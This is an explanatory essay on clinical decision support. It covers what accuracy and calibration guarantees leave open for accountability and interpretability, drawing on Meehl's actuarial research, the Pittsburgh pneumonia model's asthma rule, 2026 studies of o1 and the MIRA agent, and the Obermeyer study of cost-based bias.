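# Accountability and Interpretability in Clinical Decision Support: What Statistical Guarantees Leave Open

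## What a statistical guarantee covers, and what accountability and interpretability ask for

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or patient a prediction or recommendation about diagnosis, treatment or care. Some systems are little more than a points table for age, blood pressure and a few laboratory values. Others estimate risk from the whole electronic record. The newest are large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can propose a list of diagnoses in prose. Developers usually defend these systems with a statistical guarantee, which is a claim about how often a system is right, or how large its average error is, over a population of cases. One example is "correct in 88% of cases". Another is a coverage guarantee, which is a claim that a set of possible diagnoses contains the true one at a stated rate.

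Patients, clinicians and courts also ask for accountability, which means that an identifiable party must give reasons for a decision, bear its consequences and provide redress. Many also ask for interpretability, the degree to which a person can follow how a model reaches its output. Accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for either. How much a statistical guarantee helps someone who wants them depends on exactly what it guarantees, which takes some mathematics to state.

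### The best predictor, relative to four choices

A predictor is a rule that turns the recorded facts about a patient, x, into a prediction p(x) of some outcome y, where y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. A loss function L(p, y) puts a number on how bad the prediction p was, given what happened. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, shows how little is left to decide after that. Patients with the same recorded facts must receive the same prediction, so one can sort the population into groups by x. Let q(x) be the share of a group that has the outcome. The group's average loss is

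q(x) × L(p, 1) + (1 − q(x)) × L(p, 0),

and the best prediction for the group is whatever value of p makes this smallest. The rule that achieves this for every group is the Bayes-optimal predictor. No other rule with the same inputs has a lower expected loss.

The Brier score, a common loss, is the squared gap between the forecast p and the outcome y. If a fraction q of a group has the outcome, the group's average loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope in p is 2(p − q), so the loss is lowest when the forecast equals the group's outcome rate, p = q. If the loss instead counts only wrong yes-or-no answers, the optimal answer for a group in which 10% have cancer is "no cancer", which is right for 90% of the group but misses everyone in it who has cancer.

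Besides the loss, somebody has to choose the inputs, the outcome and the population. If 100 of 1,000 patients will develop an infection and nothing in the record distinguishes them from the rest, the optimal forecast under the Brier score is 10% for everyone. If a blood test then splits the 1,000 into 500 patients with an 18% rate and 500 with a 2% rate, the optimal forecast is 18% for the first group and 2% for the second. The patients are the same in both cases, and each forecast is the best possible given its inputs.

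Both forecasts are also calibrated, meaning that among patients given a risk of r, a fraction r have the outcome, or P(Y = 1 | p(X) = r) = r. A Bayes-optimal forecast under the Brier score is calibrated, but a forecast can be calibrated without being optimal, as the flat 10% is once the blood test is available. Calibration means that a patient's predicted risk matches the frequency of the outcome in her group, but not that the group was a good one to put her in.

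The choice of population matters because q(x) comes from past patients. If the next hospital's patients or practices differ (distribution shift), the rule that was optimal for past patients may work poorly there. Recht points out that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades even though they lose their value within years.

### From a risk to a decision

A risk estimate does not yet tell anyone what to do. Let C_FP be the harm of a false alarm (treating a patient who did not need it) and C_FN the harm of a miss (not treating one who did), each measured against the right choice for that patient. For a patient at risk p, treating carries an expected harm of (1 − p) × C_FP and not treating carries p × C_FN. Treatment is the better bet when the second exceeds the first, which rearranges to p > t, where

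t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The decision threshold, t, depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 19 times as bad, t = 1/20, or 5%. If it is 4 times as bad, t = 1/5, or 20%. A patient at 10% risk is treated under the first valuation but not under the second, though the prediction is identical and may be perfectly calibrated. Among 1,000 such patients, 100 have the disease. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, treating everyone causes 900 units under either valuation, while treating no one causes 1,900 units under the first and 400 under the second.

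The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from someone's threshold how they weigh the two kinds of error. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only at a cancer risk of 20% or more, which means he regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) uses a threshold of 10%, which means accepting nine false alarms for each true positive. People need not share the same threshold, and *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* allows thresholds to differ between patients and between clinicians.

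Statisticians include the threshold t in a measure called net benefit, which is the share of patients who are true positives minus t/(1 − t) times the share who are false positives. The decomposition of net benefit in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) includes a penalty for models that overestimate risk among patients above the threshold. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients at t = 20% and gives them an average risk of 30%. If 30 of them have the disease, the net benefit is 12.5 true positives per 1,000 patients. If only 22 do, it falls to 2.5. Good calibration therefore matters, but it cannot determine what t should be. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* calls the usual measures of predictive quality insufficient for judging a model's usefulness in a clinical decision.

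*A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* leaves the choice of threshold open, reporting the consequences per 1,000 patients at 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and other thresholds. Software that issues alerts on a ward needs a set threshold, and whoever sets it decides, for every patient on the ward, how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed case.

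### Reasons, consequences, redress

A hospital might send a patient home after its software rates her risk as low, and she might return two days later gravely ill. She may then want three different things. She may want the hospital to explain which facts counted and why it drew the line where it did. She may want some party to face consequences, such as paying, losing a licence or being forced to change its practice. She may also want redress for herself, such as a second examination, treatment, a corrected record or compensation. She can easily get one of these without the others. For example, an insurer can pay her even if nobody can explain what happened, and a doctor who can explain it may have no power to put it right. A consumer chatbot is an extreme case. It can generate reasons at any length, but Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London remarks in the Science Media Centre's *expert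 reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that such a product has no regulatory status and no liability when it is wrong.

Interpretability mostly helps people give reasons for a decision. A points table is interpretable because anyone can redo the sum and see which item pushed it over the threshold. For an opaque model, developers often offer a post hoc explanation instead, which a separate method produces afterward, such as a ranking of the inputs that seemed to matter most. Such an explanation may help, but it may also misdescribe the model, and a reader who sees only the explanation cannot tell. Even full interpretability does not justify a decision, since a patient may follow every step of the sum and still object to the threshold.

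People usually propose human review to supply what a statistical guarantee leaves out, but the term covers very different arrangements. A clinician may review each output before it takes effect, which is what people generally mean by a human in the loop. This can prevent harm if the reviewer notices the errors and avoids automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. Review after the decision, through an appeal or an audit, can give a patient redress and find a pattern of mistakes, but it comes too late to prevent the first one. People can also oversee the system as a whole by choosing the outcome and threshold, setting limits, watching the error rates and switching the system off. Rajiva Gupta, a hospital physician, describes an example in the Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. UpDoc, which the US Food and Drug Administration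 cleared in 2025, gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes within targets and limits that clinicians set. Someone is therefore accountable for the limits, even though no one may have reviewed a particular dose.

### The case for letting the statistics decide

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the opposing case in 1954, in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, and seventy years of research have mostly strengthened it. He asked only whether an expert's judgment or a mechanical formula better predicts which of a few possible outcomes will occur, given the same data about a person. About 20 studies existed at the time, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in every one, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

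Some of these formulas were crude. In 1941 Wittman tested a 30-item scale, with weights she had assigned by judgment, for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, while the psychiatric staff identified 52% and 49%. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* shows that giving every predictor the same weight is often enough to beat clinical intuition.

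Grove and four colleagues pooled the literature on health and human behaviour in a meta-analysis published in full in 2000. Grove and Meehl's earlier summary of it reports 136 studies and 617 separate comparisons. They counted a study for one side only if the gap was at least about as large as that between hit rates of 50% and 60%. The formula did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. The eight had nothing obvious in common, so they did not point to a field where clinicians do better. Experience and years of training made little or no difference. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less.

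Meehl took seriously the objection that every patient is unique. His own example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has broken his leg this week, a fact that a person would notice but that a statistical table would not include. But we can check whether a clinician is good at spotting such exceptions by counting how often the clinician is right when departing from the formula. If the clinician is right less often than the formula, Meehl thought we should ignore the clinician, and he ended his book with the warning that "always the actuary will have the final word". The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, whom Recht also quotes, added that if patients were too different to be counted together, a doctor's past experience would be no guide to the next patient either.

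Advising clinicians to use both methods does not help much. When the formula and the clinician agree, it does not matter which is followed, but when they disagree, someone has to choose between them. If clinicians always follow their own judgment in these cases, and the formula is right more often, some patients will be harmed to preserve clinicians' discretion.

Accountability can also be an argument for formulas. Clinical judgment, as Meehl defines it, happens informally in a specialist's head, and the specialist often cannot explain it clearly, whereas a formula can be inspected. A 2014 comment in the online notebook *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* argues that risk formulas used in court, even if they are no fairer or more accurate than judges, are more explicit and public, and so more open to democratic control and improvement. This is a good argument for a points table but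 a much weaker one for a proprietary model with billions of parameters.

Recht accepts the findings but regards the contest as rigged because its terms favor statistical rules. When predictions are judged by their average score, on questions with a few fixed answers and machine-readable data, the derivation above shows that the optimum is a statistical rule. The formula therefore deserves to win under those terms, but whether medical decisions fit them is a separate question.

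Prediction rules may not outperform clinicians at bedside diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) covers a limited set of studies and finds the rules rarely superior to clinical judgment. No rule in these comparisons both missed fewer diagnoses and cleared more patients than clinicians did. Usually a gain on one measure came with a loss on the other, and neither method can be called better until someone sets the threshold for trading misses against false alarms. Grove's team excluded some comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict but the formula had to be applied to everyone. That was fair for measuring accuracy, but it leaves untested the arrangement in which the formula handles most cases and a person handles the ones that look odd.

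### Two comparisons from 2026

Language models have weakened one of Meehl's conditions, since they can read a doctor's free-text notes. On 30 April 2026, *Science* published a study of OpenAI's o1 series of models. Its preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes six experiments. In the most realistic one, o1 and two attending physicians read the records of emergency patients at a Boston hospital and listed likely diagnoses at three points in the visit. Two other physicians graded the lists and mostly could not tell which came from the model. Epocrates reports that in the published version, with 76 patients, o1 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis at triage in 67.1% of cases, against 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. In the preprint, with 79 cases, the gap narrowed as more information came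 in, and by admission o1 was at 79.7% and the better physician at 75.9%.

The lead is real and was measured on real records, but it concerns a second opinion in text. Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, because emergency decisions often centre on triage, immediate management and where the patient should go. They tested the model alone, not clinicians working with it. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, also in the Science Media Centre's collection, objects that the study does not analyse where or for whom the model fails, so its errors might be concentrated among elderly patients or people who speak little English, a possibility that the 67% average does not rule out.

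In the preprint, the earlier o1-preview model was not significantly better than the physicians on "cannot-miss" diagnoses, for which C_FN is enormous. It received a perfect score for documenting clinical reasoning in 78 of 80 graded responses, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. That scale grades the written account, so a high score shows that the model can write reasons physicians find good, but not whether those reasons produced the diagnosis.

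The second comparison concerns MIRA, an AI agent, meaning a language model that can act in other software. Jakob Kather's group in Dresden built it and published the results in *Nature* in June 2026. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes how the team recreated more than 500 real cases in a simulated emergency department, where virtual patients answered questions from their documented histories. MIRA and a group of physicians could choose from the same set of over 85,000 actions, from blood tests to admission. On the 311 cases that both worked through, MIRA's diagnostic accuracy was 87.8% and the physicians' was 78.1%, according to the Hindustan Times. If that gap held in practice, MIRA would correctly diagnose 97 more patients per 1,000, and anyone who would withhold such a system owes those patients an explanation. The gap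 may understate what is now possible, since The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* notes that MIRA's underlying model was already outdated at publication.

But no patient's care depended on any of it. Xing adds in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) that the lead came mostly from conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis, and that MIRA ordered roughly twice as many blood tests as the doctors, which could explain some of the accuracy. In the peer-review file of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), one referee noted that the team had removed patients with ambiguous diagnoses from an earlier draft's evaluation, and that everyone who remained had needed admission, so the draft could not show how the agent would handle a patient who should go home. Another referee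 objected to the draft's report of a 94.6% match on patients' existing medications, against 5.1% for the physicians. The physicians could write "continue home meds", a normal instruction, but the scoring counted it as zero matches. This is an example of Recht's point that the choice of metric can decide a comparison in advance.

Better trials could meet most of these objections, so the case for human judgment should not depend on those trials failing. Even if a hospital had a predictor that outperformed its doctors on every kind of real patient, someone would still have chosen the outcome it predicts and the threshold at which it acts. Kather says that ultimate responsibility will always remain with physicians, but that does not explain how a physician can answer for a judgment she did not make and perhaps could not have improved.

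## The pneumonia model that scored asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh built a set of models to help emergency physicians decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to send home with antibiotics. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true in the hospital records, but a physician who acted on it might have sent home some of the patients most in danger. The team noticed the rule before trying any of the models on patients. People still disagree about what the case proves.

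### Whom to admit

Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, at a cost of over $3 billion. The Pittsburgh team wanted to identify as many patients as possible whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) uses the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia in 78 hospitals across 23 states. The models used 46 facts about each patient, including age, breathing rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma, to predict whether the patient would die in hospital, as about 11% did. The team fitted the models to 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

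The eight models ranged from logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, to a neural network with about 600 adjustable weights. They performed almost equally well. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% had died. Cooper and colleagues estimated that reliably showing a difference between logistic regression and any of the other models would have required between about 27,000 and 2.6 million test patients.

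Overall accuracy would have been a poor way to choose among the models. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) found this in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, using a program that learns if-then rules. When both kinds of error counted equally, the rules classified about 89.9% of the test patients correctly, but they labelled nearly everyone low risk, including 422 of the 451 patients who died. The project's clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients labelled low risk. To reach it, the team had to count a death in the low-risk group 30 times as heavily as a survivor in the high-risk group. The resulting rules put 1,521 patients in the low-risk group, of whom 15 had died, and overall accuracy fell to 44.6%. A weight of 30 means admitting anyone whose risk of death is above 1/31, or about 3.2%.

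### A true pattern that was dangerous to follow

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule learner, run on one of the project's pneumonia datasets, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, the first author, had worked on the original project. Neither of the papers discussed above prints the rule.

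Their explanation is that doctors, who know pneumonia is especially dangerous for someone with asthma, usually sent such patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than the average pneumonia patient. The models' inputs included the asthma but not the intensive care, so the models linked asthma itself with survival. If a hospital had used the low score to decide on admission, it would have sent asthma patients home without the treatment that had made the score low.

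Caruana and colleagues give no death rates for asthma patients, but invented ones show the size of the problem. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die when they go to intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model trained on the hospital's records gives them a risk of 5%, which is correct for patients treated as these were. A doctor deciding on admission needs two other numbers, the risk if the patient stays and the risk if she goes home:

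benefit of admission = P(death if sent home | x) − P(death if admitted | x).

For these patients the benefit of admission is 25% − 5% = 20 percentage points, among the largest of anyone in the emergency department. The model estimates only the second term, the 5%, and ranking patients by that alone puts those who benefit most from admission near the bottom of the list.

A better predictor would not have helped, because even the Bayes-optimal predictor for these inputs and this outcome gives asthma patients 5%, their death rate in the data. More data would only have made that estimate more precise. Tests at other hospitals would also have confirmed it, as long as doctors there treated asthma patients aggressively too. This makes the asthma rule harder to catch than the flaw in the husky classifier that Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, use as a warning.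 That model used snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies, so a photograph of a wolf on grass would expose the flaw.

The team knew that its data had this kind of gap. Every patient in the records had been in hospital, so Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption, as Ambrosino and colleagues had two years earlier. Asthma patients are a clear counterexample, but the assumption was too general to point to them. The rule about asthma made the problem visible because people could read it.

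According to Caruana and colleagues, this is why the team decided against using the neural networks on patients, even though they were the most accurate models. On a second pneumonia dataset, the neural network had a much higher AUC than logistic regression (0.86 against 0.77). The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. The team assumed that the network had also learned the asthma pattern, which they could correct in several ways, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried about patterns they had not found. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received especially aggressive care, and the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team chose logistic regression because, although it had also learned that asthma lowers risk, anyone could find the weight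 on asthma and change it.

### A model made of curves

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a method that gives up less accuracy. A generalized additive model has one curve for each input. To score a patient, one reads the height of each curve at that patient's value and adds up the heights:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ).

Here p is the predicted risk of death, x₁ to xₖ are the facts about the patient, f₁ to fₖ are the curves, and b is a baseline. The left-hand side is the log-odds of death, a scale on which contributions can add up to any total and still give a risk between 0% and 100%. A total score s corresponds to a risk of p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of −2.2 is a risk of about 10%, and a score of 0 is a risk of 50%.

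Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Curves that can bend fit the data better. In the pneumonia model, the curve for age is flat until 50, rises slowly until 66 and steeply until 90, and then levels off.

The patient in this example is a 40-year-old with asthma. In Caruana and colleagues' model, an age under 50 contributes about −0.27. The other contributions below are invented. The threshold is 3.2%, which follows from weighting deaths 30 to 1.

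| | Asthma curve as learned | Asthma curve deleted | Asthma curve redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 40 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| All other findings | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Asthma | −0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Total score | −3.67 | −3.27 | −2.87 |
| Predicted risk of death | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.4% |
| Decision at 3.2% | send home | admit | admit |

A clinician can find the asthma term, see that it wrongly lowers the predicted risk, and delete or redraw it without changing the rest of the model. But someone has to choose the new value without help from the records, which contain no asthma patients whom doctors treated at home. The edited model would predict slightly worse than the original on the old test patients, because those with asthma were in fact more likely to survive. The edit therefore has no statistical guarantee and rests on the judgment of the person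 who made it, whom others can ask to defend it.

Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be a less reliable repair. Caruana and colleagues point out that removing an input and refitting the model changes the curves of related inputs. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are also inputs, so their curves could absorb part of the asthma pattern.

In the model's other curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. Nobody in the 1990s project had noticed either pattern. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led the researchers to discover that the database contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Hospitals had apparently treated anything in that range as normal, and the database coded both normal and missing values as zero.

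Using a readable model did not reduce accuracy on these data. With ten extra terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, the additive model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for boosted trees, two methods that combine many decision trees and are hard to read. The additive model became harder to read on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, because it had more than 4,000 terms. The researchers suggest sorting the terms by how much they matter for a given patient, which makes that patient's prediction easier to read but leaves thousands of terms that no one is likely to inspect.

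### When using a model changes the outcomes

The Pittsburgh models learned from outcomes that treatment had already shaped. Once a hospital acts on a model, the model also influences treatment, and therefore the outcomes later used to check it. If a hospital had sent 1,000 asthma patients home because a model predicted a 5% risk of death, 250 would have died under the invented rates above, instead of the predicted 50. The gap would have made the model's error visible.

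The harm is harder to see when a model's prediction of a bad outcome helps cause that outcome. Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) that using a model can harm a group of patients without making the model any worse at telling high-risk from low-risk patients.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people with advanced cancer, half have fast-growing tumours, half have slow-growing ones, and all receive radiotherapy. Within a year, 60% of the first half and 40% of the second die. A model learns these rates, and doctors begin to withhold radiotherapy from anyone whose risk is above 50%, because they expect these patients to die too soon to benefit from a burdensome treatment. But in this example, fast-growing tumours respond well to radiotherapy, and 90% of the patients who have them die without it. The new policy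 therefore causes 150 more deaths among these patients, raising the total from 300 to 450.

The model now looks better than before. When a model gives only two levels of risk, its AUC is the average of two shares: the share of deaths that occurred in the high-risk group and the share of survivors who were in the low-risk group. Before the change, it was

(300/500 + 300/500) / 2 = 0.60,

and afterward it is

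(450/650 + 300/350) / 2 ≈ 0.77.

Doctors who check the high-risk patients will find that most of them did die, as predicted.

A calibration check would reveal a change, because 90% of the high-risk group now die and the model predicted 60%. But the usual response to poor calibration is to refit the model to recent data. The refitted model would predict 90%, be perfectly calibrated, and give doctors a stronger reason to withhold the treatment.

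Stable calibration isn't reassuring either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for making decisions. If 60% of patients with a score of 60% died under the old treatment policy, and 60% of similar patients die under the new one, then using the model has not changed the death rate in that group. A warning that works should look miscalibrated. If doctors give extra care to patients with a predicted risk of 30% and only 15% die, the prediction was too high because it led to care that prevented deaths. Distinguishing this from a harmful change requires knowing what would have happened to the same kind of patients without the model.

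### Accuracy first, or readable models first

The philosopher Alex John London would accept opaque models that have been shown to work. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) reports his argument that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Patients, he argues, care more that a treatment works than that their doctor can explain it. Choosing a readable model that is less accurate puts patients at risk, and London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Even small differences in accuracy could matter a great deal. If hospitals had sent home 30% of the 900,000 pneumonia patients they admitted in 1987, a model with an error rate half a percentage point higher would have labelled as low risk 1,350 more people who went on to die. Some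 evidence suggests that the public shares London's priorities. In a citizens' jury study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, participants were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in health care than in other fields.

The asthma case does not refute London's argument if we take the comparison with drugs seriously. Researchers establish that a drug works by giving it to patients and seeing whether they do better. The Pittsburgh team had shown only that its neural network predicted deaths among patients whom doctors had already treated. It had not shown that patients do better when doctors use the network, so by the standard for aspirin, the network was an untested treatment.

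Cooper and colleagues had proposed a suitable test, which was to give randomly chosen clinicians access to the model and compare how their patients fared with how other clinicians' patients fared. They ruled out randomly assigning patients to home or hospital because some severely ill people would end up at home. London's defenders can reasonably say that the proposed trial would have caught the asthma problem without anyone having to read the model.

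A trial of the model might have missed the problem. Suppose each arm had 1,000 patients, and the clinicians with the model sent home 30 people with asthma who would otherwise have gone to intensive care. At the invented rates, six more of them would die. With an overall death rate of 11%, each arm would have about 110 deaths, and chance alone would often produce a difference of about 14 between the arms. Six extra deaths would be too few to distinguish from chance, and a benefit to other patients could also offset them. The investigators could have found the problem by looking at asthma patients separately, but they would have needed a reason to do so, which reading the rule gave them.

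Causal analysis is a more direct alternative. Before fitting any model, an analyst can ask what happened between a patient's arrival and the recorded outcome, and whether the data show how similar patients fared under each choice the model is meant to guide. The records contained no data on asthma patients sent home with pneumonia. That should have been enough to stop anyone from using the predictions to send such patients home, whether the predictions came from a neural network or a points table. Causal analysis would not have supplied the missing death rate, and the analyst would still have had to know which groups doctors treated differently.

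Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma take a position close to London's in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They argue that doctors can be justified in trusting an opaque algorithm if the process behind it is reliable, which people can establish through validation, robustness tests, the record of past use and expert knowledge. But they do not think that a reliable output settles what a doctor should do. This distinction applies well to the asthma case, where the network probably predicted reliably who would die under the usual care, but nobody had shown that it could reliably identify which patients to send home.

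Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, rejects the choice between accuracy and interpretability. In Hatherley and colleagues' summary, she argues that simple models can usually match complex ones when the data are structured and meaningful, as medical data often are. She thinks nobody should use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions without first showing that no interpretable model is as accurate. The additive model's AUC of 0.857 supports her, at least for this dataset. The larger gap on the other pneumonia data, 0.86 against 0.77, is not evidence against her, because the neural network beat logistic regression there and was not compared with a model with flexible curves.

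Rudin's approach is weaker as a guarantee of safety. The rule learner's models were interpretable in that a reader could check any one rule, but each model contained between 90 and 427 rules, so checking them all took considerable work. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what every doctor knew. The patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain seem to have had the same cause, yet they went unnoticed for two decades. A false pattern that agreed with medical opinion would be even harder to spot.

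Some developers try to get around the problem by keeping the opaque model and adding a post hoc explanation. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), Ghassemi and colleagues argue that such explanations may be useful for studying a model's general behaviour but not for judging a single case, because the user often cannot tell whether the explanation makes sense and falls back on intuition. Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to images. If a method highlights part of a scan, a doctor cannot know what the model detected there, whereas "glucose" or "asthma" in a patient's record has a clear meaning.

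Both sides have a point about the asthma example. A doctor who saw "low risk, mainly because of asthma" would probably be alarmed. But if the explanation listed only the five most important factors and asthma came sixth, she would see nothing wrong. A developer who looked at the effect of asthma across thousands of patients would be much more likely to find the pattern, and could correct it before it affected anyone. Hatherley and colleagues add that explaining a judgment does not justify it. "Her risk is low because she has asthma" would accurately explain the model's output, but it would be a bad reason to send a patient home.

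Their own defence of interpretability rests largely on how people use models. Accurate predictions help patients only if clinicians act on them well, and clinicians are more likely to reject advice from a system that seems opaque. A less accurate model that doctors understand may therefore do more good than a more accurate one that they ignore. This could well be true, but it is a claim about behaviour that needs to be tested in experiments with clinicians. The asthma case offers it little support, because the danger there came from doctors following the model, rather than misreading or ignoring it, and the more closely they followed it, the more asthma patients they would have sent home.

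The case better supports the argument by Yoon and colleagues that inspecting a model for errors makes its development faster and cheaper, because researchers can find faults on a computer before they need a clinical study. A few people with some medical knowledge recognized the fault in the asthma rule by reading it, whereas a trial would have taken years and exposed patients to the model. Caruana (2017) drew a stricter conclusion in a talk, saying that an imaginary model built on the records of a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, would not be safe to use until an expert could understand and edit it. That requirement is sensible for a model whose only supporting evidence is its accuracy on past patients, but it goes too far as a general rule, because it would exclude an opaque model even after good trials had shown that it saved lives in every group of patients examined.

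### The dispute since 2025

By 2025 the two sides had moved closer together. Cinà and colleagues defend explainable AI, but they concede that explanations can be wrong, that different methods can give inconsistent explanations of the same model, and that there is no agreed way to measure how good an explanation is. They recommend a simple, readable model wherever possible, and accept that explanations cannot replace clinical trials and generally do not show what a treatment would do. They argue that developers need not choose between testing a model and understanding it, because explanations can help them discard implausible models before a trial and decide which variables the trial should balance between its arms.

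They are less persuaded by the comparison with drugs. They point out that hospitals let only trained specialists operate radiography machines, because someone has to recognise how the machine can fail. A prediction model may be more like such a machine than like a pill. Where medicine relies on treatments that nobody understands, they see a gap in knowledge that researchers should try to close rather than a precedent to follow.

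Large language models have since made Rudin's solution harder to apply. Her argument concerns structured data with meaningful inputs, but a model that reads a doctor's free-text notes has no asthma curve that someone could correct. The model can write out reasons for its answer, but these are no substitute because they may not be what produced it. Cinà and colleagues mention mechanistic interpretability, a newer line of research that tries to identify the internal parts of a model responsible for a particular behaviour.

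Even when researchers cannot read a model, they can check which patients its data leave out, as the referee of the MIRA draft did.

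## Two deployed hospital scores: care management and sepsis

The Pittsburgh team caught the asthma rule before it could affect a patient, but two later scores were already in wide use when outside researchers found serious faults in them. One was used to pick patients for extra nursing and primary care, and it predicted quite accurately what its maker had designed it to predict. The other warned hospital staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. It had done reasonably well in its developer's own tests.

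### A score that forecast cost

American health systems run care-management programs that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These services are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access that outsiders rarely get to one such algorithm's scores, its inputs, the outcome it predicted and the patients' later records.

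The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm took a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, and predicted each patient's total medical costs for the next year. The health system automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile for the program and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

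The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia.

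Both findings can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, by an average of $1,801 a year for those with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, competing demands from work and child care, discrimination, and mistrust of the health system. As an invented example, suppose a year's care costs $2,000 per condition for White patients and $1,600 for Black patients. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five then cost $8,000 each, and even a perfect forecast of cost gives them the same score.

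To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no one can know in advance, so a new model probably would not reach 46.5%.

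### Choosing the outcome

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three models of their own on the same inputs, each to predict a different outcome. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The first three columns of figures show how much of each year's total came from the roughly 3% of patients the model ranked highest.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in top group |
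|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on the outcome it was built to predict, so a developer who wanted the most accurate of the three would first have to choose which outcome to judge them by. Accuracy can't settle that choice, and neither can calibration, because both are measured against an outcome already chosen. Yet the choice nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the top group.

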